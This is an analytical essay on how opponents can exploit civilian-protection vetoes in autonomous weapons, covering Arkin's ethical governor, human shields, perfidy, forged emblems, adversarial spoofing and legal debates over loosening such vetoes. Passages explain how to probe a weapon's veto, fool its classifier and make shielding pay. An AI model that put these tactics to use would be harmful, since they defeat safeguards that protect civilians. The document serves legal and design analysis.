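# How opponents exploit civilian-protection vetoes in autonomous weapons: human shields, perfidy and spoofing

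## How a civilian-protection veto works and how an opponent can trigger it

*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them, though states have not yet agreed on a common definition. Some designs include a civilian-protection veto, a rule or component that blocks an attack when it detects a protected person, object or behaviour, such as a civilian, a hospital or a soldier with raised hands. An opponent who can predict what will trigger the veto has a reason to trigger it. Fighters can hold civilians next to a missile launcher, dress as civilians, paint a red cross on an ammunition truck or feed the weapon's sensors a false signal.

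Writers disagree about how to solve this problem. Some would loosen or remove the veto. Others would keep it whatever the opponent does, or limit it to a few cases that are hard to fake. Some would have people, rather than the machine, make the hardest judgements.

Designers include such vetoes to keep a weapon within the law of war. Many of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and to which the United States and Israel are not parties. Its rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians may be targeted only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The treaty's rule of proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage.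 This rule permits some civilian deaths, so a machine that applies it needs a figure, or at least a category, for how many. Each military also issues its own orders on when troops may use force, called rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law.

### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes such a veto in enough detail to follow step by step. Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally credit the group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe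 limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that decides to fire and the hardware that fires.

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) defines the governor's task formally. Let $\rho$ be the response that the robot's control software proposes, and let $P_{l\text{-}unethical}$ be the set of lethal responses that break a rule. A response can reach the weapons only if $\rho \notin P_{l\text{-}unethical}$. If it fails this test, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response $\varnothing$, in which case the robot does not fire.

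To apply the test, the software turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It recomputes these statements on every cycle. If someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need, the governor then runs four checks in a fixed order.

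The first check is identification. For each object, the perception system outputs a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and $\lambda$ measures how certain the classification is. Before the mission, people set a threshold $\tau$ for each class. If $\lambda$ falls below $\tau$, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre to get a better view. A high threshold spares more misidentified civilians but also lets more real fighters go. It also lets an opponent block an attack just by looking ambiguous, without having to pass for a civilian.

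The prototype then checks the prohibitions, which it stores as logical formulas. The formula protecting cultural property is TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark. If any active prohibition evaluates to true, the attack cannot go ahead. If the prohibition applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor changes the target's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise, it reports the violation, and the planning software looks for another course of action.

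If an attack breaks no prohibition, the governor then searches the mission's rules of engagement for an obligation to fire, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". One such obligation is enough, but without one the robot holds fire, even against a lawful target. In a companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that this extra condition makes clear who is responsible for the use of force, because someone wrote the obligation and the operator must read and accept each one before launch.

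The last check compares the expected harm with the importance of the target. It draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths rather than merely tolerate them as a side effect. The software starts with the most effective weapon and considers each position from which a release would destroy the target. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. If the harm is still too high for a target of that importance, the software tries a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot does not fire.

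The threshold for "too high" depends on a table that sets military necessity (the importance of destroying the target) against collateral damage (the harm to civilians and their property).

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the prototype permits |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration. The weapon data are also invented, but they illustrate the trade-off. In these data, a GBU-12 guided bomb is 90% effective against a convoy of two to four vehicles and endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile is 20% effective and endangers them within 20 feet, while a chain gun is 2% effective and endangers them within one foot. An opponent who uses a few well-placed bystanders to force the robot down this list gains a good deal even if the veto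 never blocks an attack, because the robot attacks with a weapon that will probably fail.

How easily people can change a rule depends on where it comes from. Each constraint has a flag marking it as active or inactive, and the governor ignores the inactive ones. Rules of engagement are kept in a short-term store because they vary from mission to mission. Law-of-war constraints are kept in a long-term store, where any change needs "two-key" permission, like a lock that two people must open together.

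The companion report applies the same idea to overriding the governor during a mission. If the governor has forbidden an attack, two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation. The system lists the constraints the attack would violate, the operator ticks them off one by one, and a record of the override goes to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can cancel an attack without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override to fire, so that the system can "only err on the side of not firing".

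That asymmetry protects civilians, but an opponent can exploit it. A proposed attack has to pass all four checks, so the opponent can block it by making any one of them fail. The designers' safeguards also slow the response to a known trick, because a commander who suspects a forged red cross cannot simply switch off the rule about hospitals.

A trick could also affect more than one target because of the ethical adaptor, a component that Arkin and colleagues describe alongside the governor. After each strike, the adaptor estimates the actual damage and adds to a running total that they call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. Noncombatant deaths raise the total, and deaths beyond the number allowed for a target of that importance raise it further. As the total passes preset thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum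 it loses all of them until people have reviewed the mission, unless operators explicitly take responsibility for an override. The total never falls during a mission, so an opponent who hid civilians at a target could in principle use one strike to disarm the robot for the rest of its mission.

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. An uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route through two kill zones. The first contains a cemetery, and the second contains a hospital and an apartment building. The control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so only the governor can prevent one. No important targets are in the area, and the designers set military necessity at 2.

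In one test, the aircraft finds a group of enemy fighters inside the kill zone, at a funeral in a cemetery. It identifies them with confidence, and the control software issues the command to attack. The prototype classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on targets near such landmarks applies and the governor suppresses the attack. The governor also passes the reason to the planning software, which can inform the human commander.

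The other test puts an enemy convoy between the hospital a short distance to the west, the crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south, all of which the aircraft should avoid hitting. No prohibition covers the convoy, and a rule obliges the aircraft to attack convoys, so the software searches for a release position. It rejects one position because a GBU-12 dropped from there would damage the hospital. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because a target of this importance does not justify that much harm. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and it permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

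The cemetery rule refers to where the target is, so it protected the fighters there from every weapon on board, including the Hellfire missiles with their 20-foot radius. Parking near the hospital did not save the convoy, because the hospital rule, as the prototype applies it, refers to what the bomb would damage, and the software could aim around the building. A well-informed enemy would therefore choose the cemetery. Failing that, the convoy could park right against the hospital wall, where there might be no release position that spares the hospital, or bring more civilians. A full bus in place of the taxi might have raised the estimate from low to medium, and the table forbids an attack at medium when necessity is 2.

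The simulations test only the governor's logic. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies assume accurate identification of targets and supply the relevant facts as part of the scenario. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that such accuracy is beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines to surpass people at it eventually. Nobody tries to deceive the sensors in either scenario, so the results don't measure how often a clever opponent could make the system report a cemetery or a hospital that is not there.

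### The Afghan cemetery, July 2006

The cemetery test has a real precedent, which is re-enacted in the companion report as "Taliban Muster in Cemetery". In July 2006, US forces in southern Afghanistan watched a large group of suspected Taliban fighters from the air and did not strike. The episode became public that September, when NBC News published an aerial photograph of men standing in rows.

Accounts differ on the size of the group. NBC counted 190. The military acknowledged that it had considered bombing a group of more than 100, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. An Agence France-Presse item, which Space Daily ran together with Motlagh (2006) in *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO*, gives about 100. NBC reported that Army officers wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but that rules of engagement against attacks on cemeteries prevented them.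 One unnamed officer recalled the excitement of having the group in the drone's sights, then the frustration when the officers realised they could not attack.

The military confirmed the decision but did not confirm that a rule required it. In its statement, it called the group a "tactically viable enemy target" and refused to discuss rules of engagement. It said that after watching for some time, its forces had concluded that the men were in a cemetery and were probably burying insurgents killed nearby earlier that day. The claim that a rule prevented the officers from attacking therefore rests on what unnamed officers told NBC. The claim is plausible, and the military's wording does not contradict it.

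People who worry about exploitation sometimes have this sort of case in mind. It shows that restraint can make an attacker give up a large target and can anger the people who have to exercise it, but it does not show an enemy exploiting a rule. If the military's reading is right, the men had gone to the cemetery to bury their dead, and the rule happened to cover them. The publicity is perhaps more worrying than the event, since anyone who followed the news in September 2006 learned that US forces had held back from attacking a crowd of fighters because of where they stood. Defense officials seem to have recognized this, as they told reporters that they could not promise to avoid such sites in every battle because militants often sought cover in them.

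The simulated version is also harder to change than the real one. NBC described a rule of engagement, which commanders can revise, but the prototype classifies its cemetery rule under the laws of war, which puts it behind the two-key lock. Additional Protocol I is narrower. It prohibits acts of hostility directed against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. It is far from clear that every burial ground qualifies, or that shooting at fighters standing in one counts as an act against the site. A veto broader than the law gives civilians and their property a margin of safety, but it also gives fighters more places where they are protected from attack.

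### Four ways to set off the veto

An opponent can deliberately make a veto fire through a genuine trigger, in which a protected person or object is present, or a false trigger, in which none is. Of the four tactics below, human shields produce genuine triggers and the other three produce false ones.

A **human shield** is a civilian or other protected person whose presence is used to keep a military target from being attacked. Additional Protocol I forbids armed forces to use civilians in this way. The tactic works against the ethical governor mainly by raising its harm estimate. Each additional civilian near the target brings the estimate closer to the level at which the table forbids an attack. Fighters who move into a working hospital get a similar result because the governor's prohibitions protect hospitals. In both cases, the sensors and software are working correctly. How far shielding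 changes what the attacker may lawfully do is disputed.

**Disguise and false surrender.** Fighters can dress as civilians, pretend to be wounded or pretend to surrender, then open fire. Such acts may amount to perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after leading them to believe that the law requires them to protect you. Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, gives the example of a white flag used to lure an enemy into the open, and counts posing as a civilian or medic in order to kill among the worst violations. Case Matrix Network cites a 1972 judgment in which Nigeria's highest court ruled that rebels may not pose as civilians during military operations. Camouflage, decoys and misinformation, however, are lawful ruses. Wearing civilian clothes only to escape is not perfidy under the definition above, because the disguise is not used to kill, injure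 or capture anyone.

An opponent can exploit the governor's first check with a disguise, which lowers the governor's certainty that the target is a combatant, and the second with a false surrender. Under the treaty, people who surrender stay protected only while they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The governor's published algorithm reclassifies a surrendering target as a noncombatant but has no step to reverse this.

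A protective emblem, such as the red cross or red crescent, marks people and objects that the law protects. Additional Protocol I prohibits its improper use whether or not anyone dies as a result. An opponent can easily trigger a machine's rule against attacking hospitals by putting a red cross on the roof of an ammunition store, and this works more reliably the better the machine is at recognising the emblem.

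Spoofing means feeding a sensor or classifier a signal that makes it produce a false output. One form is the adversarial input, a pattern or signal designed to make a machine-learning model misclassify what it senses. Unlike a forged emblem, which would also fool a human observer, an adversarial pattern may not resemble anything to a person, even when the classifier identifies it as a school bus. The governor cannot guard against this on its own because it applies its rules to statements from the perception software and processes false statements the same way as true ones.

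A remedy for one kind of trigger can be useless or harmful against the other. Adding a second sensor to check the camera may expose a painted cross or an adversarial pattern, and a narrower veto of the kind that Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz propose would address the same weakness. But a second sensor does not help when a family is chained to a missile launcher, because it will confirm that the family is there. If the force instead responds to human shields by moving every row of the harm table up a level, attacks on shielded targets will go ahead and kill the shields, and other civilians whom nobody placed near a target will die too. Deactivating the hospital rule because some crosses are forged has the same defect, since it removes protection from every real hospital to deal with a few false ones.

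Some triggers are partly genuine and partly deceptive. An ambulance carrying both patients and rifles has real patients to protect, but it also disguises the rifles. A commander who sees only that the veto fired cannot tell which kind of trigger caused it, which is part of why choosing a remedy is hard.

### Whether anyone has exploited a machine veto in the field

Searches of the public record found no case of an opponent exploiting a machine veto on a weapon in service. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the searches were incomplete and a military that lost targets this way would have good reason not to disclose it. Opponents may also have had few vetoes to exploit, since the weapons used in publicly known autonomous attacks had no civilian-protection veto, according to reporters' descriptions.

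*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that about two years earlier, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. The manufacturer's chief executive, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets and that his company expected everything in the selected area to die. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica, describes the attack as a one-off trial. The drones flew to the front line and then switched to a mode called "Terminator", which was supposed to find and attack any target in a given area. A weapon with those instructions would not stop for a real red cross, so an opponent would gain nothing by forging one.

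In the second case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that it ran on a type of Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz explains that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without any link to a human, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. He mentions no component that checked for civilians before the drone dived.

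Most drones at the front may still be semi-autonomous. A Ukrainian commander cited by InternetUA said his pilots use only systems of this kind, in which people always make the key decisions. An enemy who wants to stop one of these drones has to influence its pilot's decision, and the evidence on how well that works comes from decades of ordinary warfare.

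## The case for loosening or removing a veto that opponents exploit

Military lawyers developed the argument for loosening a veto before autonomous weapons existed. They applied it to pilots and gunners, whose restraint an enemy can also exploit. They reasoned that a strict rule against attacking rewards fighters who abuse it, and so endangers the people it is meant to protect. Supporters therefore want attackers to hold back less often.

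### Why a strict rule may reward its own abuse

The case for loosening a veto is stronger for machines because they apply a rule the same way every time. Two human pilots who see a crowd near a missile launcher may decide differently, and the enemy cannot know which of them is overhead. Some writers expect machines to be harder to trick than people because machines feel no fear, stress or sympathy. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei see some merit in this view, but they think a system that reliably follows its rules is vulnerable because an opponent can probe it and map its behavior.

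An opponent could probe the veto without access to the software by parking old lorries at various distances from a clinic and noting which ones the drones destroy. A few losses would show roughly how far the clinic's protection extends.

Using that knowledge can also be cheap, since the paint to mark an ammunition store with a cross costs far less than the store. Each success spares a target and shows other units what works. White, Kwik and Velenczei point out that an army can commit ordinary perfidy only as often as it finds people willing and able to do it, whereas software can repeat a successful deception across a whole fleet of vehicles. The attacker's drones probably share software too, so a trick that stops one may stop them all until engineers change the veto.

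When opponents exploit a rule that protects civilians, the side that obeys it is at a disadvantage. *Taliban Tactics May Have Led to Civilian Deaths* (Gilmore, 2006) quotes General James Jones, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, on insurgents in Afghanistan who attacked from among civilians to discourage return fire. Jones said this made it "very difficult for us to get at them". He was explaining an engagement near Kandahar in which civilians had died, so he had a reason to stress the enemy's part. The civilians' presence there had not stopped aircraft from attacking.

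Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli professor of international law, objects to restraint that goes beyond what the law requires. In *Concluding Remarks* (2011), he calls fighters who ignore the law while accusing others of breaking it "free riders". He had heard at a conference of military lawyers that commanders in Afghanistan were cancelling lawful airstrikes, some of them essential to the mission, to avoid any civilian deaths at all, but he doesn't say how many strikes were cancelled. Because he defends the law itself, his argument supports loosening an overly broad veto to match the law more than it supports loosening it further.

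The case for loosening the veto also rests on incentives. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, argues that an attacker who accepts extra responsibility for shielded civilians gives the defender an "incentive" to expose other civilians to the same risk. Rubinstein (2011), in *Human shields in modern armed conflicts*, opens with Winston Churchill's complaint about an aggressor "sheltering behind the innate respect for law of its opponents". On this view, a softer rule would, over time, leave fewer civilians next to targets.

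That is a prediction about how opponents behave, and it could be wrong. Blum (2011) considers whether the law should hold stronger armies to stricter limits, and says the answer depends partly on the extent to which weaker enemies would abuse those limits.

### The opponent's choice in numbers

An example with invented figures shows when an opponent gains by triggering a veto. Suppose the opponent loses 10 units if a site is struck. If the opponent does nothing, the attacker strikes the site with probability 0.8, for an expected loss of 8. Triggering the veto uses 2 units, in paint or in the effort of moving people, and cuts the probability of a strike to 0.1. The expected total loss is then $2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 3$, so triggering the veto reduces the opponent's expected loss by 5 units.

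More generally, let $L$ be the value of the site to the opponent, $c$ what the opponent gives up to trigger the veto, $p_0$ the probability of a strike if the opponent doesn't trigger it, and $p_1$ the probability if they do. The opponent gains from triggering the veto whenever $c < L(p_0 - p_1)$. Loosening the veto raises $p_1$.

| Probability of a strike after the opponent triggers the veto | Opponent's total expected cost | Saving compared with doing nothing |
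|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strict veto) | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 (no veto) | 10 | −2 |

At 0.6 the opponent no longer gains by shielding a site, which is the result that supporters of loosening want. But when the probability of a strike on a shielded site rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the opponent still does better by shielding it. An attacker who loosened the veto that far would kill more human shields without deterring anyone. In this model, partial loosening is the worst policy for civilians, unless other opponents have less to gain from shielding and give it up sooner.

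Increasing what the opponent loses by triggering the veto would also close the gap, without loosening the veto. If the opponent lost more than 7 units instead of 2, it would no longer benefit from triggering even the strict veto. Reliable punishment might raise the loss that far.

The example also assumes that the opponent gains nothing when civilians die. Suppose instead that a strike killing shields is worth 3 units to the opponent in propaganda and recruits. The opponent's total becomes $2 + p_1(10 - 3)$. With the veto loosened to 0.6, the total is 6.2. With no veto, it is 7.6, which is still less than 8, so no amount of loosening would stop this opponent from using shields.

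Some opponents want to provoke fire that kills civilians, and holding fire denies them those deaths. Some of the best evidence that such opponents exist comes from writers who want to shift responsibility to the defender. Parks recalls that in November 1968 the enemy fired rockets at his unit's headquarters in Vietnam from the outskirts of Da Nang on market day. He thought they hoped American guns would reply and kill as many civilians as possible. The Americans recognised the plan and held their fire. Estreicher (2011), in *Privileging Asymmetric Warfare?*, likewise describes guerrillas who endanger civilians to invite a response that will bring them recruits and international support.

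If an opponent forges a red cross on an ammunition store with no civilians inside, however, a strike gives it no bodies to display, and the original figures apply. Loosening the veto should therefore deter false markings better than it deters the use of real civilians as shields, though it would also put real hospitals at greater risk.

### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei use the term "compliance paradox" for the problem that the better a military's systems recognise and respect protected status, the easier they are to exploit. Suppose a classifier recognises a red cross 60% of the time. A forged red cross will then fail four times in ten. If engineers raise the recognition rate to 99%, real ambulances become much safer, but so do nearly all the fakes, including a convoy of armed robots posing as medical transport.

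White, Kwik and Velenczei use this to argue for a legal ban on the deception, though it could easily serve as an argument for loosening the veto. They reason that if the law allowed opponents to trick machines with protective signals, states would have a strong incentive to make their systems disregard those signals, and the wounded would lose their protection. To avoid that, they want lawyers to treat such tricks as perfidy, which the law already forbids, and engineers to build systems that resist exploitation without giving up the protections.

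Someone who favours loosening the veto can accept the diagnosis but doubt that a ban is the remedy. In the example, a ban works by raising $c$, the cost of triggering the veto, and it will not raise $c$ much for an opponent who expects to escape punishment. White, Kwik and Velenczei acknowledge that intent may be hard to prove, because a state could blame the deception on an unforeseen quirk of a learning system. But a loosened veto that fails to deter leaves civilians worse off than before, while a failed ban does not.

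### Making the defender responsible

Lawyers who favour shifting responsibility to the defender start from who controls the civilians. W. Hays Parks worked for more than 30 years as a lawyer at the US Defense Department and directed the writing of its Law of War Manual, according to the Air Force JAG Corps' *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*. He argued in 1990 that under customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do, the defender and the civilians themselves are mainly responsible for keeping civilians away from targets. The attacker usually does not know where they are and can't move them, beyond giving a warning.

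Parks argues that an attacker owes the same ordinary care whether or not the defender uses human shields, and that the defender is responsible for the resulting deaths. He compares placing civilians around a likely target to lining them up in front of a firing squad. When he asked many supporters of Additional Protocol I what an attacker should do if a defender forces civilians to stay at an obvious military target, they invariably cited the treaty's requirement to cancel attacks that would cause excessive harm. He thought this requirement was impractical and encouraged more shielding, and he wrote that any rule that gives one side a military advantage is "doomed to failure".

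Parks did not oppose all restraint. During the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, B-52 navigators had orders to bring their bombs home unless they were completely certain of the aiming point. In the 1986 raid on Libya, strict rules of engagement led several crews to abandon attacks they could still have carried out accurately. But he thought such cases were a poor test for a general rule, because the objectives were limited and national survival was not at stake. A general rule also has to work in the worst wars. This suggests that even if an autonomous weapon's veto suited a single raid, perhaps no army would keep it switched on in a war for survival.

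In the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and U.S. Views on Targeting Law* (2021), US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard describes a dispute over Parks's reading of the law. Marty Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects that Parks would not count civilians near a lawful target, the very people the proportionality rule is meant to protect. Richard replies that Parks never fully rejected proportionality and recorded in 1986 that it bound all states as customary law. He also notes that US and allied air forces now analyze proportionality before they strike. Parks's argument about incentives doesn't depend on his account of customary law, and it is more useful for deciding how to design a veto.

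Samuel Estreicher of New York University puts less weight on custom. He calls the danger to civilians a "joint product" of attackers and defenders, so law that aims to reduce it has to give both the right incentives. *Should We Expand the Duties of Defenders in the Law of Armed Conflict?* (2010), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, summarises a talk in which he argued that lawyers load duties on the Israeli military and pay little attention to those of Hamas. He listed defenders' duties from existing treaties, including to avoid using human shields, to refrain from perfidy and to keep military objects out of crowded areas as far as feasible.

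One can accept that whole list without loosening the limits on attackers, because courts could punish defenders more often instead. Estreicher goes further in a working-paper abstract that appears in the NYU Journal of International Law and Politics' *Estreicher on Defender's Duties in Armed Conflict*, arguing that what an investigator can feasibly expect of an attacker depends in part on how far the defender has met its own duties.

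### What designers would change

"Loosening" could mean several quite different changes to a weapon, and someone might support one and reject the rest.

One way to loosen the veto would be for the machine to count civilians whom the enemy had placed around a target but give their deaths less weight. Dinstein makes the legal argument for this in *Distinction and Loss of Civilian Protection in International Armed Conflicts*. He accepts that proportionality still applies when a defender forces civilians to act as shields, but thinks the test of excessive harm "must be relaxed" to allow for the enemy's conduct having made high casualties likely. He would leave voluntary shields out of the count, since he regards them as taking a direct part in the fighting. He also cites the British military's 2004 manual, which lets a commander take the enemy's unlawful conduct into account when judging proportionality.

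This change would affect the ethical governor's last check. If shields had raised the harm estimate for a convoy from low to medium, a discount might bring it back to low, and the attack could go ahead. But a programmer would have to decide how much a shield's life counts, and Dinstein gives no figure. The software would also have to tell shields from local residents, and voluntary shields from captives. People struggle with these distinctions too. In *A Chink in the Armor*, Artz (2012) mentions Iraqi civilians who gathered at palaces in Baghdad during the first Gulf War after an offer of food, and doubts that anyone could easily call them voluntary.

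A narrower form of the discount, which Artz attributes to Amnon Rubinstein and Yaniv Roznai, would apply only to opponents who use shields systematically. The bystander's safety would normally come first if one frightened fighter grabs a bystander, but if an army routinely shields its launchers with civilians, the attacker could add the value of ending the practice to the value of the target. Commanders, rather than the machine, could make that judgement between missions.

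Estreicher (2011), in *Privileging Asymmetric Warfare (Part II)?*, rejects weighing civilian lives against the value of a military objective. He reads the ban on excessive harm as forbidding only force beyond what a concrete military objective requires. Applying this reading to the governor would keep the search for the least harmful weapon and firing position but delete the table that sets a ceiling on harm. Shields could then change how the machine attacks, but their number alone could not prevent the attack.

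The NYU Journal of International Law and Politics post on Estreicher's working paper raises the question of whether letting commanders consider the enemy's violations when deciding how many civilian deaths to accept would bring back reprisals against civilians, which Additional Protocol I forbids. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The same objection applies to discounting. Supporters can answer that commanders who apply a discount are still aiming at the target, not the civilians. That answer is weaker if commanders also count the value of deterring future shielding, because the deaths are then partly a message to the enemy.

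One way to loosen the veto is to raise the certainty it requires, so that the machine holds fire only if it is very sure that it is looking at something protected. Estreicher again comes closest to this position. He argues that perfidy and shielding may affect how much checking of a target is feasible, but he does not propose a numerical threshold for software.

Requiring more confidence before the veto applies does nothing about human shields, because the sensors are correctly detecting real civilians. It may also work badly against forgeries. A fresh red cross on a fake ambulance could score 98% while a muddy one on a real ambulance scores 80%, so a 95% threshold would protect the fake and expose the patients. The commander needs to know whether the vehicle is really an ambulance, and a clear view of the emblem cannot settle that. Suppose half the vehicles with red crosses in a district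 carry weapons. Even perfect recognition of the emblem would leave only a 50% chance that a given vehicle was genuine. A machine set to require a 90% chance would ignore every red cross in the district, including those on real ambulances. It would also reverse the legal presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

Commanders could keep the veto but override it when they suspect a trick, as Arkin's two-key override already allows. They would override it case by case, so a forged cross on one building need not remove protection from every hospital. But an override requires a working radio link and enough time to use it.

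Commanders would have to use an override often to remove the opponent's gain. In the invented example, if an override restores the chance of a strike to 0.8, they would have to override about five vetoes in seven to bring the average up to 0.6. They may not want to, because permission to strike does not prevent bad publicity. Parks had an aerial photograph showing about 200 trucks full of military equipment parked in and around the cultural centre in Haiphong, North Vietnam. He thought the building had lost its legal protection because of the trucks, but he recognised that an attack would have given North Vietnam worldwide headlines about the bombing of a "cultural center".

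**Removing the veto.** Artz argues that human shields should never prevent an attack on a military target. She draws on behavioural psychology, which finds that people soon stop putting money into a broken drinks machine because they expect a drink every time, but keep playing a slot machine because it pays out only occasionally and the next coin might win. She thinks armies that sometimes hold fire and sometimes attack encourage opponents to keep using shields in the same way.

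She argues that only a uniform response can end the habit. Always holding fire would make shields reliable, and she fears that regular armies would then adopt them. She cites the Bosnian Serb forces who took 370 United Nations troops hostage in 1995 and tied them to bridge supports in Sarajevo to ward off air strikes. The remaining uniform response is to always attack. Her reasoning also counts against milder forms of loosening, since a discount or an occasional override would still reward shielding some of the time and so sustain the habit.

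Artz's plan requires every army to respond in the same way indefinitely, which human commanders have never managed. A fleet of machines running the same software could come much closer. But the theory also works only if shielding brings no benefit once attacks proceed. Artz observes that the deaths of human shields can bring their captors a victory in public opinion, so opponents may still gain from using them.

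Artz acknowledges that this would do more harm at first. She expects shield users to take more people, more often, and to choose those most likely to make an attacker hesitate, such as children. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, because people often try harder when a habit stops working before they give it up. Artz bases her prediction that shielding would then die out on psychology textbooks, not on the record of an army that tried it, so her forecast of early deaths is better supported than her forecast that shielding would end.

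## The case for keeping the veto whatever opponents do

Artz's plan would let some captives die so that armies take fewer captives later. Writers who would keep the veto think attackers have no right to make that trade, and they doubt that armies would take fewer captives. Most of them accept that the proportionality rule can permit an attack on a shielded target, but they insist that a shield count in full, like any other civilian.

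### What attackers owe to shields

Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, made this case in 2015 against a passage in the US Defense Department's new Law of War Manual. The passage said that letting human shields block attacks under the proportionality rule would "perversely encourage" their use. In Just Security's *The Defense Department's Indefensible Position on Killing Human Shields*, Haque took this to mean that no number of dead shields could make an attack disproportionate, even if the enemy had forced them to be there. The department changed the passage in December 2016. In Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*, Haque reads the new text to mean that harm to shields can now make an attack unlawful.

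In Haque's main example, an attacker can strike a minor target from the north, killing ten passers-by, or from the south, killing twenty people whom the enemy is holding there. If captives don't count, the northern attack might be unlawful and the southern one lawful. Haque finds this absurd, because the twenty have done no more than the ten to forfeit their rights. Giving captives less weight, rather than none, could lead a machine to the same result. If programmers gave a captive less than half the weight of a passer-by, the ethical governor would choose the southern attack as less harmful, even though it would kill twice as many people.

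Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, objected in Just Security's *Human Shields and the DOD Law of War Manual* that the manual still required attackers to take feasible precautions. Haque, in *Human Shields and Proportionality*, answers with the example of a fighter who flees into a hospital, where even the most careful weapon available would kill half the patients. An attacker who used that weapon would have taken every precaution, but Haque thinks the attack would still be wrong. The example also counts against Estreicher's reading of the law, because a machine with no limit on harm could bomb the hospital unless some other rule stopped it.

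On this view, the attacker owes its duty of protection to the civilians, so the opponent can't cancel it by cheating. A bank robber who grabs a cashier doesn't release the police from their duty to the cashier. Van Schaack's *Human Shields* (2017) finds the same principle in treaty law, which often lets a state suspend an agreement that the other side has seriously broken but makes an exception for humanitarian rules that protect people. In *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to interpret the Geneva Conventions, calls it a "fallacy" that one side need comply only if the other does. It warns that the law could not survive the spiral of reprisals that would follow.

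Parks held the defender mainly responsible when human shields die. Haque agrees that the defender is responsible but denies that this reduces the attacker's responsibility, since the attacker still chose to fire. Van Schaack would divide liability between them, as courts do when both drivers are at fault in an accident.

Dunlap rejects the starting point in *Human Shields*, arguing that the law of war mainly governs the warring parties and doesn't give individuals private rights. If individual rights did decide the matter, he adds, soldiers and the civilians the enemy will endanger later would have them too. He fears that an opponent with enough captives could build a legal "fortress" around its most important forces.

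Van Schaack answers that bad weather and faulty equipment also stop lawful attacks, and that an army should treat shields as one more obstacle to overcome lawfully. Her comparison explains why an attacker might have to accept a loss, but it doesn't deal with incentives. Unlike the weather, opponents can respond to an army's restraint, and they may use more shields if shields work.

Haque answers the incentive argument more directly. He refuses to take protection away from individuals in the hope of reducing total deaths, and compares doing so to terror bombing, which the law forbids even if it would shorten a war and save civilians overall. Dunlap could reply that terror bombing aims at civilians and an attack on a shielded launcher does not. That difference is real, so the comparison probably won't persuade anyone who cares mainly about total deaths.

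### Signs that protect only while attackers honour them

A red cross on a hospital roof protects the patients only because attackers hold back when they see it. If attackers start to ignore red crosses because some are false, every real hospital loses that protection, and its staff lose their reason to mark it. White flags depend on the same restraint. Fighters who have watched drones kill people under a white flag gain nothing by raising one, so they may fight on and kill more of the attacker's soldiers.

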